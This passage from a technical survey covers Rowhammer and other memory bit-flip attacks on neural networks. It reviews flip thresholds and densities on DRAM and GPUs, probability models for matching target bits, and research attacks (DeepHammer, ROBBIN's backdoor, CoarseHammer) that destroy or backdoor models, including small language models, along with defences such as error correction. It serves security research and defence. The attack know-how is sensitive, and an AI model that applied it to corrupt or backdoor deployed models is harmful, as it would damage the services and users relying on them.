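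That is more than enough for most recent memory. Lin and colleagues cite thresholds of 139,000 activations for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. Smaller, more tightly packed cells are easier to disturb. For HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, the reported threshold is around 20,000.

These figures are for particular chips under particular conditions. Hammering the row on only one side of a victim row can take several times as many activations to cause flips as hammering the rows on both sides. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022) describes a study of 248 DDR4 and 24 DDR3 chips that examined how temperature, the time a row stays open and the victim cell's location affect vulnerability.

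### Refreshing the likely victims

Since DDR4, memory manufacturers have built a defence called target row refresh into their chips. The chip tries to identify rows that a program activates unusually often, and uses part of the normal refresh time to refresh their neighbours. It misses some access patterns because it can track only a limited number of rows or samples activations only at certain moments.

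Blacksmith, a program that searches for such patterns automatically, found flips on all 40 DDR4 modules its developers tested. Gerlach, Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten other modules and found flips on eight (*A Rowhammer Reproduction Study Using the Blacksmith Fuzzer*, 2023). The defence evidently makes Rowhammer harder on DDR4 but does not prevent it.

DDR5 has proved more resistant. Its standard adds refresh management, a command the memory controller can send to give the chip extra time to refresh likely victim rows. Later work found that processors' memory controllers do not use it. *TFL* reports that the first successful attack on DDR5 flipped bits in only one of ten modules, and attributes this to the memory controllers and the mitigations rather than to sturdier cells.

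If the cells are no stronger, a better access pattern should bring the flips back, and Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) found one in *Phoenix*. They worked out how the newer defence chooses rows to refresh, and found that its blind spots were considerably fewer than those of the DDR4 versions and were spread over many refresh intervals. Their attack still flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested.

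All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers warned against assuming other manufacturers' modules are safe. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the flips. These results are counts of modules with at least one flip, so they show that DDR5 is vulnerable but not how many of its cells can flip.

### Flips in graphics memory

This evidence did not cover GPUs until Lin and colleagues tested three NVIDIA models with error correction switched off. They hammered four banks on each, for about 30 hours per bank. An RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, produced eight flips, with at least one in each bank tested. A laptop RTX 3080 and an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, produced none. Error correction inside the A100's memory chips could have hidden single flips.

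Lin and colleagues tested the eight flips on five ImageNet classifiers, placing each model at 50 random positions and reporting the lowest accuracy for each cell. The attacker shares the victim's GPU and can influence which part of the victim's model lands on a known flippable cell. One flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Across the five models, eight placements were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy.

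The flip changed the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight from 0 to 1, which can multiply the weight by 65,536. Two other cells lined up with mantissa bits and had almost no effect in any placement. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so a similar attack on 32-bit models did little damage.

The same flips would have done much less damage to 8-bit integer weights. Of the six 0-to-1 flips, three were in bit 6 of a byte and three in bit 0, so they would have changed a weight by 64 steps or by one. The experiment is strong evidence that Rowhammer can destroy a floating-point model on a real GPU, but weak evidence about quantised weights. In a block-quantised model, the same flip would change a 16-bit scale as much as it changed a floating-point weight, but the scales make up few of the model's bits.

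The count of eight flips also understates the memory's vulnerability, because the hammering could activate each row only about 16,000 times between refreshes. All the flips had thresholds between 12,300 and roughly 16,000 activations, and a cell that needed 20,000 would not have flipped.

Hu, Brown and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *GDDRHammer* with a more effective hammering method. On the same four banks of one RTX A6000, it found 379 flips, compared with 11 for the earlier method. They then surveyed 25 GPUs for six hours each. Sixteen of the 17 RTX A6000s had flips, with typical thresholds around 11,000 activations. None of the eight RTX 6000 GPUs from the newer Ada generation had any, and Hu and colleagues leave the reason open. All 25 GPUs used Samsung memory, so the survey provides little evidence about other suppliers' memory.

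The demonstration attack flipped bits in the tables that control access to GPU memory, not in a model's weights. This gave it read and write access to all the memory of the GPU and the host computer. An attacker with that access could presumably overwrite any weight directly, even one stored in cells that Rowhammer cannot flip.

### One unit for flip density

Hu and colleagues report flips per gigabyte, while Blacksmith reports flips in 256 MB. A gigabyte holds about 8,590 million bits, so dividing flips per gigabyte by 8,590 gives flips per million bits. The A6000 survey's average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte is therefore 0.12 flips per million bits.

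Abumandour and colleagues used Blacksmith's patterns to measure the density of flippable cells on a server with two Samsung DDR4 modules. They found 20,088 in 64 MB, or 37.4 per million cells. The worst module in Blacksmith's original tests had about 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

| Memory | Flips or errors per million bits |
|---|---|
| Undervolted SRAM at p = 1% | 10,000 |
| DDR4, worst of 40 modules in the original Blacksmith tests | 64 |
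| Samsung DDR4 in a server (Abumandour and colleagues) | 37.4 |
| DDR4, one region with a fixed pattern (Gerlach and colleagues) | 6.2 |
| Sixteen vulnerable RTX A6000s (Hu and colleagues) | 0.12 on average, from 0.03 to 0.47 |
| One RTX A6000 (Lin and colleagues) | 0.002 |

In the earlier example of a million 8-bit weights, undervolted SRAM at p = 1% would corrupt about 80,000 bits. The memory storing the same network would contain about 500 flippable cells on the worst DDR4 module and about one on an average RTX A6000. With the eight flips of the original GPU experiment, the chance of that memory containing even one flippable cell would be about 1 in 70.

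The number of flips can vary more between modules than between types of memory. Across the 40 DDR4 modules, the number of flips in 256 MB varied nearly 10,000-fold, from 14 to about 139,000. Even among 16 GPUs of the same model, flip density varied 17-fold.

Flip counts also depend on how intensively the researchers tested. On the main GPU in the 2026 survey, a complete sweep of four banks gave 758 flips per gigabyte, while six hours of random tests on six banks gave 1,869. Hammering each row more times also produces more flips. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Wordline Voltage* (Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues, 2022) cites tests that activated each aggressor row 30,000 times. In those tests, some chips from 2019–2020 had 2 flips per million cells, and some from 2016–2017 had 0.004.

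Flip counts can exceed the number of flippable cells when a test flips the same cell more than once. Hu and colleagues count each location once, but not every study does. Double counting matters most for the highest figures, such as the 12 million flips that Blacksmith's developers counted in 16 MB of one LPDDR4X phone memory. That would be 9% of the bits in those 16 MB if no cell was counted twice. The memory was refreshing at a quarter of its standard rate during at least part of the test, which left much more time for hammering between refreshes. Some phone memory may therefore be far more vulnerable than anything in the table.

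Even at the same density of flippable cells, Rowhammer gives an attacker more control than undervolting, because hammering disturbs only nearby rows while a lower voltage exposes every weak cell in the affected memory at once. At 37.4 flippable cells per million, an 8 KB row would contain two or three if they were spread evenly. But Gerlach and colleagues found the flips concentrated in a small subset of rows, so most rows have fewer than that and some have many more.

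### Direction and the data around the cell

The share of flips in each direction varies. The split was almost even on the Samsung DDR4 server, with 10,113 flips from 0 to 1 and 9,975 from 1 to 0. On GPUs, six of the eight flips that Lin and colleagues found went from 0 to 1, as did 347 of the 379 in the later sweep.

The second GPU figure may exaggerate the imbalance. Hu and colleagues tested with the data pattern that produced the most flips, which alternates rows of 0s and 1s. By the usual convention, the victim rows in this pattern hold the 0s, and a cell holding 0 can only flip to 1. However, the reverse pattern consistently produced the fewest flips, so the bias is probably real.

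The amount of hammering could also affect which way bits flip. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports that when both sides of a row are active, the first flips from 0 to 1 need significantly fewer activations than the first from 1 to 0. With much more hammering, 1-to-0 flips become more common. GPU attacks barely exceed the threshold for flipping bits, so they may mainly cause the early 0-to-1 flips.

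Whether a cell flips also depends on the data around it, partly because opening the aggressor row drives the bitlines to that row's stored values. A victim cell leaks more when its voltage differs from its bitline's. In detailed tests of two bit flips in GPU memory, Lin and colleagues found that the bits directly above and below the cell changed how often it flipped, but the data around it in its own row mattered more.

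Researchers usually search for flippable cells by filling memory with simple repeating patterns, because these expose many flips. A row of weights holds quite different data, so a cell that flipped reliably in a row of 0s may flip less often, or not at all, once the row contains part of a model. A density of flippable cells measured with the pattern that causes the most flips is therefore probably too high for stored weights.

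### Stable positions, unstable thresholds

The positions of the weakest cells are fairly stable. *HARE* (2026) describes tests on 180 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers, in which researchers shortened the memory's timings to worsen the disturbance. The weak cells and rows were still those that ordinary hammering exposes. Similarly, lowering the voltage of SRAM adds new faults but keeps the old ones.

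The number of activations a row withstands before a bit flips is much less stable. *Variable Read Disturbance* (Olgun, Bostancı et al., 2025) measured this threshold repeatedly under fixed conditions for rows in 160 DDR4 and four HBM2 chips. In 1,000 measurements of one row, the highest threshold was 3.5 times the lowest. For about 97% of the rows, the threshold varied under every tested combination of temperature, data pattern and row-open time. For the rest, it varied under at least one.

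The changes were unpredictable. For 22.4% of the rows, the lowest value appeared only once in 1,000 measurements. In a longer test with 100,000 measurements per row, one row did not reach its lowest value until measurement 94,467. Repeating that many measurements for every row in a single bank would take about 29 days, and a lower value could still appear later.

Variation in a row's threshold is a greater problem for defenders than for attackers. A defence that refreshes victim rows before they flip has to allow for the lowest threshold a row will ever have. Olgun and colleagues tested a defence that decides partly by chance when to refresh victims. They estimate that configuring it for a threshold 10% below the lowest measured value reduces performance by 5.9%, and that configuring it for one 50% below reduces performance by 45%. An attacker can hammer well beyond the usual threshold if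 the refresh window leaves enough time. On GPUs, where the window leaves little time for hammering beyond the threshold, the same variation could make a known flip appear in one attempt and not in the next.

Moving a memory module to another computer can greatly change how many bits Rowhammer flips. Gerlach and colleagues used four machines with the same processor, mainboard, power supply and settings, all in one room. During 12-hour searches with randomly chosen memory, the number of flips on a single module ranged from 0 to 18,142. When they then fixed the memory region and access pattern, the most extreme case was an average of 13,282 flips on three machines and none on the fourth.

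The module was the same, so the fourth machine had presumably stopped the pattern from working. Flips also differed between modules of the same model. An attacker who maps the flippable cells in one module therefore cannot expect the map to fit a victim's module of the same model. Even a map of the victim's own module may fail if it was made in a different machine.

### Why a lower wordline voltage reduces flips

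Lowering a DRAM chip's supply voltage can cause errors or prevent them, depending on which supply is lowered. Chips from DDR4 onwards have separate supplies for the array and the wordlines. The array supply, typically 1.25 to 1.5 V, powers the sense amplifiers and most other circuits. Lowering it weakens and slows the signals, which causes the errors described earlier. The wordline supply, typically 2.5 V, only opens rows.

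The voltage swing on the aggressor's wordline also causes the disturbance in the victim. A smaller swing weakens the wordline's electric field on nearby electrons and its coupling to other wires. Yağlıkçı and colleagues tested this on 272 DDR4 chips by lowering the wordline voltage in 0.1 V steps while keeping the array supply at its normal level.

On average, the number of flips fell by 15.2% and the threshold rose by 7.4%. In the best cases, flips fell by 66.9% and the threshold rose by 85.8%. The average gain is small compared with the variation Olgun and colleagues later found within single rows.

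Some rows became more vulnerable. The number of flips rose in 15.4% of them, by up to 11.7%, and the threshold fell in 14.2%, by up to 9.1%. Yağlıkçı and colleagues suspect that the lower wordline voltage no longer turns the cells' transistors fully on, so a cell recovers less charge before its row closes and can lose less during hammering before it flips.

The same weakness limits how far an operator can lower this voltage. With standard timings, 208 of the 272 chips still worked reliably at the reduced voltage. The other 64 needed a longer activation wait, simple error correction or more frequent refreshes for some of their rows.

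The separate supplies also complicate comparisons with DDR3 chips, which generate the wordline voltage internally from the array supply. When Chang and colleagues undervolted DDR3L modules, they may therefore have lowered both voltages, weakening both the stored signal and Rowhammer's disturbance.

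## Whether the chosen bits can be flipped

An attacker needs both a list of damaging bits and a map of flippable cells, because each selected bit has to be stored in a cell that Rowhammer can flip in the required direction. The chance of this depends on the density of flippable cells, the number of bits the attack needs, and how many substitutes the attacker will accept.

### The odds of a match

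Operating systems usually assign memory in pages of 4 KiB, which hold 32,768 bits each. A page of weights can go into any free page-sized slot in physical memory, called a frame, but its bits keep their order. Bit 5,000 of the page therefore lands on cell 5,000 of whichever frame it goes into. If the attacker can influence which frame that is, they can use any frame with a flippable cell at position 5,000 to target that bit.

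Abumandour and colleagues use this to estimate the chance of a match. They assume that each cell is flippable with the same probability p, independently of the others. (In this section, p is that probability and not the bit error rate.) A given frame lacks a flippable cell at the right position with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attacker has tested m frames and needs r bits in r different pages. The paper divides the frames evenly between the pages, so each page has m/r candidates. The chance that every page finds a match is

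(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r.

One gibibyte of memory contains 262,144 frames. At 0.01 flippable cells per million, an attack that needs one exact bit has a 0.0026 probability of finding a match. For 28 bits, the average that the progressive search needs for ResNet-20, the probability is about 10⁻¹¹³. On the DDR4 server with 37.4 flippable cells per million, the same formula gives a near-certain match for one exact bit, but a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵ for 28.

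That last figure is far too low for an attacker who can choose freely among the frames. If the frames are divided evenly, one reserved for the first page cannot hold the second, even if it is unsuitable for the first. Abumandour and colleagues drop this restriction in their simulations and let any frame hold any target page. At 37.4 per million, about ten of the 262,144 frames have a flippable cell at any given position, so two of the 28 pages would rarely need the same frame. The chance of matching all 28 is then roughly (1 − (1 − p)^m)^r, or 99.8%.

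| Flippable cells per million | One exact bit | 28 exact bits, frames divided evenly | 28 exact bits, free choice of frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26% | 10⁻¹¹³ | 10⁻⁷² |
| 1 | 23% | 10⁻⁵⁷ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 | 93% | 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁹ | 12% |
| 37.4 | 99.99% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.8% |

On sparsely vulnerable memory, by either calculation, an attacker has almost no chance of flipping a fixed list of 28 bits. If the attacker can freely choose the memory frame, the chance of success passes 50% at about 14 flippable cells per million, which is within the range measured on DDR4. Control over placement can therefore matter as much as the vulnerability of the memory.

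### What the formulas leave out

Both calculations leave out the direction of the flip. If half of the flippable cells can only go from 0 to 1 and the other half only from 1 to 0, as on the DDR4 server, a cell at the right position has an even chance of flipping the wrong way, which halves p. With a free choice of frame, the chance of matching all 28 bits on that server falls from 99.8% to about 81%.

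They also assume that a flippable cell flips on every attempt. If each of the 28 flips worked 95% of the time, all 28 would work in only 24% of attempts.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because flippable cells cluster. In the DDR3 memory that *DeepHammer* used, more than 60% of the pages with any flippable cells had at least two. If the same number of cells were independent, about a quarter to a third would. Clustering within a page barely changes the odds for one exact bit, which depend on how many frames have a flippable cell at that bit's position. But it helps an attack that needs two bits in the same page, since a single frame must then have both cells. Without clustering, putting the 28 bits two to a page would lower the paper's probability of 10⁻¹¹³ to about 10⁻¹⁶⁴.

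Clustering is a nuisance for most attacks. A frame with the right flippable cell probably has others, and hammering can flip those too, changing weights that the attacker did not select. *DeepHammer* reports that extra flips, surprisingly, made its attack less damaging, perhaps because its search chooses each flip to work with the ones before it.

Fixed lists are also a poor description of what an attacker has to do, because substitutes for unreachable bits are often available, as described earlier. In one test on VGG-16, the researchers behind *DeepHammer* ran their search, treated the bits it had found as protected, and searched again. They did this for ten rounds, and the later attacks were not noticeably weaker. (This test ignored the memory's limits.)

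### Searching among the bits that can flip

*DeepHammer* was the first attack to reduce quantised networks to random guessing with Rowhammer on real hardware. It adds a map of flippable memory cells to the progressive search. At each step, it selects the most damaging bit for which some frame has a cell at the same position that flips in the required direction. It selects at most one bit per page, so no frame needs two suitable cells.

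The experiments covered 12 combinations of network and task, with 8-bit weights and between 270,000 and 138 million parameters. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing in every network, after as few as 2 flips in MobileNet-V2 and as many as 24 in ResNet-18. For ResNet-20, the search needed 21 flips under the physical limits, compared with 20 when it could use any bit.

The researchers found about 600,000 flippable cells in a 4 GB module, or roughly 17 per million. That is an average of 18 cells for each of the 32,768 bit positions in a page, so the search could match almost any target bit to a flippable cell.

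To imitate less vulnerable memory, the researchers kept only a random sample of these cells and repeated the search for four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Share of cells kept | Cells per million | AlexNet and VGG-11 | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | Guessing | Guessing | Guessing |
| 1% | 0.17 | Guessing | Guessing | 15.75% accuracy |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | Guessing | Attack falls short | Attack fails |

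At the lowest density, about 600 flippable cells remained, so no more than 2% of page positions had one. ResNet-20 fills only 66 pages and has few bits at those positions. The other three networks have at least 61 million parameters each, so the search has far more candidates. A larger model can therefore be easier to attack on memory with few flippable cells, even if it needs as many flips.

Hammering from only one side of the victim row produced a similar result. It exposed 3,344 flippable cells, and the attack still broke AlexNet with 7 flips and VGG-11 with 6, but it did not break the other two networks.

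After a restart, the memory controller may encode data differently before storing it, so a cell that used to turn a 1 into a 0 now appears to do the opposite. The cell's position stays the same, so the attacker only has to test the flip directions again. Collateral flips are harder to avoid. *DeepHammer* suppresses them by controlling the data in the neighbouring rows, assuming that only the bits directly above and below a cell affect it. The later tests on GPU memory, where data in the victim's own row mattered more, suggest that this may not work on every device.

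The attack also assumes an attacker with a lot of access, who shares the machine, knows the weights and can read the file that contains them. Mapping a single bank of memory took about five hours, but the attack itself then took less than ten minutes.

### Designing around every flip

*ROBBIN* includes collateral flips in its attack plan. The goal is a backdoor that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when a small patch appears in one corner of the image. This is harder than ruining the network, because a stray flip can reduce accuracy enough to reveal the attack.

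The method first scores each pairing of a weight page and a frame by adding up the estimated contribution to the backdoor of every flip the frame can produce in that page. For each page, it then tests the 20 best-scoring frames by applying all of each frame's known flips to a copy of the network and measuring the effect. It keeps the frame that most improves the backdoor without pushing normal accuracy below a set limit. If no frame improves the backdoor within that limit, the page goes into a frame without flippable cells.

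Here a frame matches a page if its flips are useful on balance, whereas the formulas above require it to flip a particular bit.

The tests used CIFAR-10 networks and three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. For the 8-bit versions, the paper gives these figures:

| Module | Pages with flippable cells | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 70 flips in 16 pages | 201 flips in 48 pages |
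| Micron | 36.7% | 86 flips in 14 pages | 391 flips in 23 pages |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 79 flips in 13 pages | 434 flips in 22 pages |

Flippable cells also cluster strongly in the SK Hynix module. If they were independent, a module with 7.1% vulnerable pages would probably have no page with four or more flips among the roughly 262,000 in the study. The attack on ResNet-20 found 16 pages that averaged more than four flips.

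On all three modules, the networks gave the chosen wrong answer for about 90% or more of the images with the trigger, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The 8-bit ResNet-20 lost about five percentage points of accuracy on average, and VGG-16 lost about two.

Earlier backdoor attacks did worse with the same flip maps. One designed to flip a single bit per page achieved about 63% success on the 8-bit VGG-16, after as many as 3,409 flips. OneFlip, designed to flip a single bit in an entire 32-bit floating-point model, worked well for ResNet-20 on the least vulnerable module. With VGG-16, collateral flips lowered the model's accuracy from 93% to between 52% and 75%, depending on the module. More flippable cells can therefore hinder an attack that needs precision.

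The bit flips account for much less of the attack's success than the reported rates suggest, because the trigger patch often works on an undamaged network. In a test of a possible defence on the Micron module, the researchers kept ResNet-20's weights out of all vulnerable pages. This restored normal accuracy to 91%, but the trigger still worked in 62% of images for the 8-bit version and 49% for the 32-bit version. The bit flips raised those rates to 95% and 90%, respectively.

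That defence would leave between 7.1% and 60.9% of memory unavailable for weights. *ROBBIN* suggests excluding only the pages with the most reproducible flips, but does not test whether an attacker could adapt.

The attack relies on repeatable flips. In one victim row from each of three modules, the number of flips varied considerably with short hammering but settled after about 500 refresh windows, or 32 seconds at the standard interval. In that time, a cell with an unstable threshold has many chances to flip, and it stays flipped once it does. This is encouraging for an attacker, but three rows are little evidence about whole modules, and a stable number of flips does not by itself prove that the same cells flipped each time.

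The attacker also has to know the weights, share the machine and influence where the model's pages are placed in memory. The flips affect only the copy of the model in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor, and inspecting a freshly loaded copy would not reveal it.

### Accepting any bit in a fragile tensor

CoarseHammer, which accepts a flip in any bit of a high-precision tensor, loosens the requirement further. Abumandour and colleagues give a second formula for this case. If L target bits lie in C pages and the frames are again divided evenly, the chance that at least one target bit can flip is

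1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C).

The exponent is larger than for one exact bit because each frame now has L/C chances on average instead of one. At 0.01 flippable cells per million, the result for six image and speech networks ranges from 94.8% to almost 100%. The lower figure corresponds to about 1,100 target bits per page, or about 35 biases of 32 bits each.

Comparing 94.8% with the earlier 10⁻¹¹³ exaggerates the difference, because the first is the chance of landing one useful flip and the second is the chance of landing all 28 flips of a complete attack. CoarseHammer also usually needs more than one flip, though it needs fewer than most searches and does not depend on any particular flip.

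To check whether the choice of tensor matters, Abumandour and colleagues ran a control in which the selected bits could come from anywhere in the model and every one of them flipped. After up to 64 flips, the median accuracy of most models barely changed. The accuracy of the speech network DS-CNN fell to chance in 33.4% of runs, compared with at most 12.5% for the language models.

Choosing bits at random from only the high-precision tensors gave the much higher success rates reported earlier. ResNet50 was the hardest of the six smaller networks to break, with a success rate of 89.8% and a median of 14 flips in the runs that succeeded. Qwen2.5 was the hardest of the language models to break, with a median of 24 flips.

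### A simulated contest on sparse memory

The next test took into account that only some memory cells can be flipped. Abumandour and colleagues simulated 1 GiB memories with four very low densities of flippable cells and ran four attacks on the six smaller networks. They simulated 400 memories for each combination of density and network.

| Attack | What it knows | How it handles the memory | Result |
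|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | Weights and test data | Chooses its bits first and flips those that happen to match | Never reached guessing |
| *DeepHammer* | Weights and test data | Searches only among flippable bits | Never reached guessing at the lowest density |
| B3FA | 90% of the weight bits | Selects flippable sign bits in large weights | Reached guessing only for ResNet8, in at most 2% of runs |
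| CoarseHammer | Architecture | Uses any flippable bit in a target tensor | Up to 84% of runs at the lowest density |

The lowest density tested was 0.01 flippable cells per million, or about 86 in the whole gibibyte. CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing more often than the other attacks did, on every network and at every density tested.

*DeepHammer* failed even though, at the two lowest densities, it flipped more bits than CoarseHammer on every network. Its flips were in 8-bit weights, where each one could do only limited damage. It had earlier succeeded against AlexNet and VGG-11 at 0.017 per million, but that test gave it about 600 cells to work with, seven times as many as in the simulation. Those networks also have at least 61 million parameters, while the largest network in the simulation has 23.5 million.

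Which attack does best also depends on the criterion for success. If an attack only had to reduce accuracy by a tenth, *DeepHammer* would have done better than CoarseHammer in four of the 24 combinations of network and density, and B3FA would have done better in one. CoarseHammer is better at destroying a model on very sparse memory, but a search with full knowledge of the weights can sometimes do better when the aim is only to impair the model.

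### Ten models on a real server

Abumandour and colleagues then ran CoarseHammer on their DDR4 server, with the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence turned on. They mapped the flippable cells in 256 MiB of memory. The victim was a separate program that loaded a model into the same machine's memory.

Here the attacker could not assign a particular page to a particular frame, because the operating system randomises the program's memory layout at each start and the target tensors end up in different pages. The order in which the program requests memory varies much less, and the attacker can learn it from a dummy model with the same architecture and random weights. The attacker can then influence which frames the program receives around the time it loads the target tensors. The attacker never finds out which of those frames hold a target, and so hammers all of them.

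The table gives the results with 32 prepared frames. "Useful flips" is the average number of target bits that flipped each time the victim loaded the model.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Useful flips | Median accuracy after attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 3.0 | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 13.9 | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 10.0 | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2% | 2.5 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
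| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 5.3 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 2.4 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 60.4% | 129.7 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2.6 billion) | 56.5% | 124.8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion) | 62.2% | 128.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion) | 63.3% | 129.7 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

All ten models became useless or nearly useless in the median run. The language models received many more flips because their normalisation weights fill whole pages, so almost any flip in a target page hits a normalisation weight. In the smaller networks, the biases occupy only part of a page. ResNet8, for example, had an average of 7.3 target pages in the 32 prepared frames, and the rest of the flips fell elsewhere in the program's memory.

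Those stray flips can crash the program, though this happened in fewer than 3% of runs with 32 frames, and never with the language models, even with 128 frames. Using fewer frames reduces the side effects but also the chance of a useful flip. With four frames, ResNet8, DS-CNN and DenseNet121 received a useful flip in fewer than half of their loads, while ResNet18, ResNet50 and the language models received one in at least 98.9%.

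The attack took 24 to 32 seconds, not counting the much longer time needed to map the memory beforehand. It is the strongest evidence so far that an attacker without the weights can destroy a quantised model through Rowhammer. It does not confirm the simulated result for memory with 0.01 flippable cells per million, because the server's memory had 3,740 times as many.

### Training, range limits and extra exits

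CoarseHammer's targets depend only on the architecture, so they stay the same when an operator keeps training a deployed model. Abumandour and colleagues trained the six smaller networks for 50 further rounds while flipping up to four bits in each round. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every run for four of the networks. Training repaired part of the damage in the other two, but accuracy still fell to that level in 92% of runs for ResNet18 and 44% for ResNet50. With 4-bit and 6-bit weights, the attack still succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on ResNet8 and ResNet18, and in 96% on Llama 3.2.

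Range restriction is a defence that limits each layer's outputs to values seen during training. It works well against faults that produce very large numbers. The team tested one version, Ranger, on the same six networks, assuming that every selected bit flipped, and found that CoarseHammer's success rates did not change. An 8-bit network already clips its outputs to a fixed range, and in 91% of the layers Ranger's limits were exactly the ends of that range. The defence therefore has no effect when a damaged bias holds a channel at either limit.

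Narrower limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed between 96.8% and 100% on the other five networks.

Aegis adds small classifiers at several depths of the network and, for each input, takes the output from one chosen at random. A flip in a late layer cannot affect an output taken from an earlier layer. Against the progressive bit search, Aegis can raise the number of flips needed by a factor of up to 38.4.

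The extra classifiers added very little protection against CoarseHammer. ResNet18's accuracy still fell to the level of random guessing in every run, after a median of six flips instead of four. Most of the targets lie near the start of the network, in layers whose outputs reach at least eight of the nine exits, so one fault can corrupt the answers from nearly all of them. Even when the researchers trained the extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's own flips, the attack succeeded in 99% of runs, with a median of ten flips. This test also assumed perfect placement, so the additional flips might be a somewhat greater obstacle on real memory.

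### What the attacker still needs

CoarseHammer does not need the weights or test data, but the attacker must still be able to run a program on the same machine as the victim. For the placement to work, that program must also run on the same processor core at the right time. Cloud services and shared edge devices sometimes allow this, but a server that runs only its owner's software does not, unless the attacker has already broken in.

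The attacker also has to know the model's architecture, including the size of each tensor and the order in which the program loads them. This is easy for a public model. For a private one, Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker can recover the architecture with published techniques, such as measuring how long the model's operations take or, for language models, studying the answers to queries. An attacker who gets the architecture wrong could put the flippable frames in the wrong place.

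Finally, the target tensors have to be in memory that Rowhammer can affect. Biases kept in an accelerator's on-chip SRAM would be out of reach, and *T-BFA* assumed this arrangement for biases and normalisation parameters. The server test used ordinary main memory, whereas large language models mostly run from high-bandwidth memory on GPUs, so the test gives little direct information about the systems that serve the largest models.

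Some defences would break the attack earlier. The operating system could reuse freed frames in a random order, which would prevent the attacker from steering pages to them but would somewhat slow the system and fragment memory. It could also keep different programs' data in physically separate rows. Abumandour and colleagues cite a design called Citadel that does this with an average memory overhead of 7.2%, and an older one, ZebRAM, that can need up to 50%. Either design would stop Rowhammer attacks between programs, whichever bits the attacker wanted to flip.

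An attacker with enough privileges does not need flippable cells to change a model's weights. *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* is a study of such attacks that the security company Eclypsium produced with NVIDIA, according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). CNN reported on it on 29 October 2026 (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The study concerns tampering through the firmware and software of the computers that run a model (Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026). A compromised component at that level can change the weights in memory after the usual checks have approved them, so the study is not evidence that Rowhammer can flip the bits an attacker wants.

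## What error correction stops

SECDED repairs any memory word with a single wrong bit, so it removes almost all faults when errors are rare and scattered. It protects much less when errors are common or several fall in the same word. The program then either stops or carries on with corrupted data, depending on how many bits are wrong.

### One, two and three wrong bits

In the classic form of the code, every bit in a word has a number, and each check bit covers the group of bits whose numbers have a 1 in a particular binary place. When the controller stores a word, it sets each check bit so that the group, including the check bit itself, contains an even number of 1s. An extra check bit does the same for the whole word.

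Suppose bit 5 flips. In binary, 5 is 0101, so two of the groups now contain an odd number of 1s. The failed checks form the binary number 0101, which gives the position of the error. The count for the whole word is also odd, as expected after a single error, so the controller flips bit 5 back.

If bits 3 and 5 both flip (0011 and 0101), the group they share still has an even number of 1s. The failed checks form 0110, which points to bit 6, although bit 6 is correct. But the whole word still has an even number of 1s, and a single error would have made that number odd, so the controller reports an error that it cannot repair.

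A third flip, in bit 9 (1001), makes the count for the whole word odd again. The failed checks form 1111, so the controller flips bit 15, which was correct. The word now has four wrong bits, but the controller records a successful correction. Some three-bit errors form a number that matches no bit, and a controller can report these. How often this happens depends on the code.

A repaired bit has no effect on a neural network. An error that the hardware detects but can't repair usually stops the program, so the operator loses service but gets no wrong answers. If the hardware silently miscorrects an error, the network keeps running with corrupted weights.

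### How much random error SECDED can repair

If each of a word's n bits is wrong independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one error is about np when p is small, and the chance of two is about n²p²/2. Making p ten times smaller therefore makes single errors ten times rarer and double errors a hundred times rarer. The table applies the exact formulas to 64-bit words and ignores errors in the check bits.

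| Bit error rate p | Words with one error | Words with two or more | Share of wrong bits beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 13.5% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.19% | 6.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.002% | 0.6% |

The network in the earlier example, with a million 8-bit weights, fills 125,000 such words. About 16,800 of them would be uncorrectable at p = 1%, and two or three at p = 0.01%.

At the higher rate, SECDED repairs only about half of the wrong bits and uses an eighth more memory. Training with clipped weights works better at that rate. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, it lowered the test error more than halving p did.

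SECDED is very effective at low error rates. A model with 8 billion 8-bit weights fills a billion 64-bit words. At p = 7 × 10⁻⁷, it would have about 45,000 wrong bits, but on average only one word would contain two.

### Correction in undervolted FPGA memory

Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (*Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, 2019) tested SECDED on the FPGA boards whose faults they had measured earlier. The boards' memory blocks have spare cells in every row, which provide 8 check bits for each 64-bit word.

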